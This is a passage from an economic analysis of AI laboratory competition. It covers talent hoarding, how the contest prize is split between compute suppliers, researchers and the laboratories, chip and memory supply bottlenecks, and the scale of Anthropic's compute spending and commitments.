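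Hiring from a competitor also changes both sides of the ratio. Suppose two equal laboratories each have 1,000 equally good researchers. With the usual prize and a weight of 0.4, one more researcher is worth about $10 million over the whole contest if hired from a university, but $20 million if hired from the rival. The rival would pay up to $20 million to keep that person, so the two laboratories can bid up salaries substantially without anyone moving.

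About $10 million of the $20 million comes from weakening the rival, so a laboratory might hire someone it has no good use for. *Startup Acquisitions* (2023) models this as "talent hoarding", in which large firms buy startups for their staff. Hoarding harms society by putting talented people in the wrong jobs, even though the startups would not have competed with the buyers. Hoarding is most likely when a firm can spot a valuable team before its competitors do. The paper suggests that firms could also hoard talent through direct hiring.

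Companies rarely publish what individual researchers earn. Epoch AI mentions that Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg offered top researchers "enormous compensation packages" and personally delivered soup to some of them. The figures above also suggest that experience is scarce, since the average employee costs Anthropic more than three times what a junior research scientist there earns. Some of the difference may come from shares and other costs besides salary. The figures are consistent with strong competition for senior staff, but they do not show how much of the pay comes from companies trying to keep staff away from rivals.

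### Do suppliers end up with the gains?

Many people think chip makers will collect most of the profits from AI. CNAS's *Who Will Make Money on AI?* (2026), a discussion paper from an American think tank, finds that semiconductor companies have already earned substantial revenue, while AI developers' path to profit is uncertain.

In the contest model, suppliers can receive only what the laboratories spend, and that spending depends on how many laboratories compete. The next table uses r = 1 and weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

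| Number of equal laboratories | Share of the prize spent on compute | Share spent on researchers | Share the laboratories keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| 3 | 40% | 27% | 33% |
| 5 | 48% | 32% | 20% |
| 10 | 54% | 36% | 10% |

Two laboratories thus keep half the prize between them even if supply is fixed. Suppliers would receive nearly all of it only if there were many laboratories, the contest were more decisive, or laboratories paid a large premium to deny each other inputs.

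Whether suppliers can keep high margins depends first on how fast they can expand. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025 was advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory in one unit. TSMC added capacity and the shortage eased during 2025, but memory then became the main bottleneck. Despite these shortages, the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025. Demand grew faster than supply in early 2026, and the price of renting a chip rose by about 30 percent between the start of the year and May.

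Memory may take longer to catch up. SK hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030 because factories take time to build and the technology is getting harder, though a seller negotiating long contracts benefits if buyers believe this. In May, Epoch AI forecast that the memory bottleneck would last through 2027. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, notes that memory has traditionally been a boom-and-bust industry but sees long contracts replacing that pattern for now. If memory makers all expand at once and demand slows, that pattern could return.

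Processors are easier to get than advanced packaging or high-bandwidth memory, because AI chip makers can outbid the makers of phones and computers for factory space. Four American chip designers used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of its advanced processor production, according to Epoch AI. The supply of processors to AI can therefore be fairly elastic even when factories are full, though it will become less elastic as AI takes a larger share.

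Laboratories can also avoid Nvidia's margin by using other chips. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent years building software that distributes its work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Anthropic is also arranging its own data centres to depend less on cloud providers that compete with it. But the alternative chips also need scarce memory. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* finds that Amazon buys memory directly to lower its cost, which removes an intermediary's profit but not the memory maker's.

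Competition among chip designers may therefore move profits to memory makers before it lowers the price of compute. Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75 percent to between 71 and 72 percent in the next quarter. Rising costs have also led it to revise its pricing for the next financial year, according to *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026). If Nvidia passes those costs on, laboratories will pay for the memory shortage through higher chip prices.

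Large buyers might instead hold prices down by buying less. *It's Not Over 'til the Fat Lady Sings* (Driskill and Vrooman, 2014) compares two clubs that take the price of talent as given with two that foresee how their hiring affects it. In one example with a fixed pool of players who would accept a price of 1, both pairs hire the same players, but the first pair pays 1.37 and the second pays 1. If chip makers would accept $10,000 for the $30,000 chips in the earlier example, two laboratories that foresaw how their buying affects the price would save $10 billion each.

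This result holds only if the laboratories choose quantities and let the price adjust. If they set budgets, as Madden thinks clubs do, the price returns to $30,000. Two laboratories also have little power over a market in which others buy most of the chips. The rise in rents and the margins of Nvidia and SK hynix suggest that buyers have not held prices down. Buyers may have more influence over suppliers that want long contracts. Epoch AI notes that some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines, which would increase supply as well as secure them a share of it.

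Anthropic's accounts show that compute suppliers receive only part of its revenue. In the second quarter of 2026, it spent $5.6 billion on compute, or 48% of its $11.6 billion in revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that the company's compute bills have grown more slowly than its sales.

How the money is divided also depends on who bears the risk. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months after September 2026. Its revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, so if sales stopped growing, these commitments would take all of a year's revenue. If sales keep growing fast, Anthropic keeps more of the gain because many of its obligations are fixed. Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell compute to Anthropic, share in that gain because they have also invested in the company.
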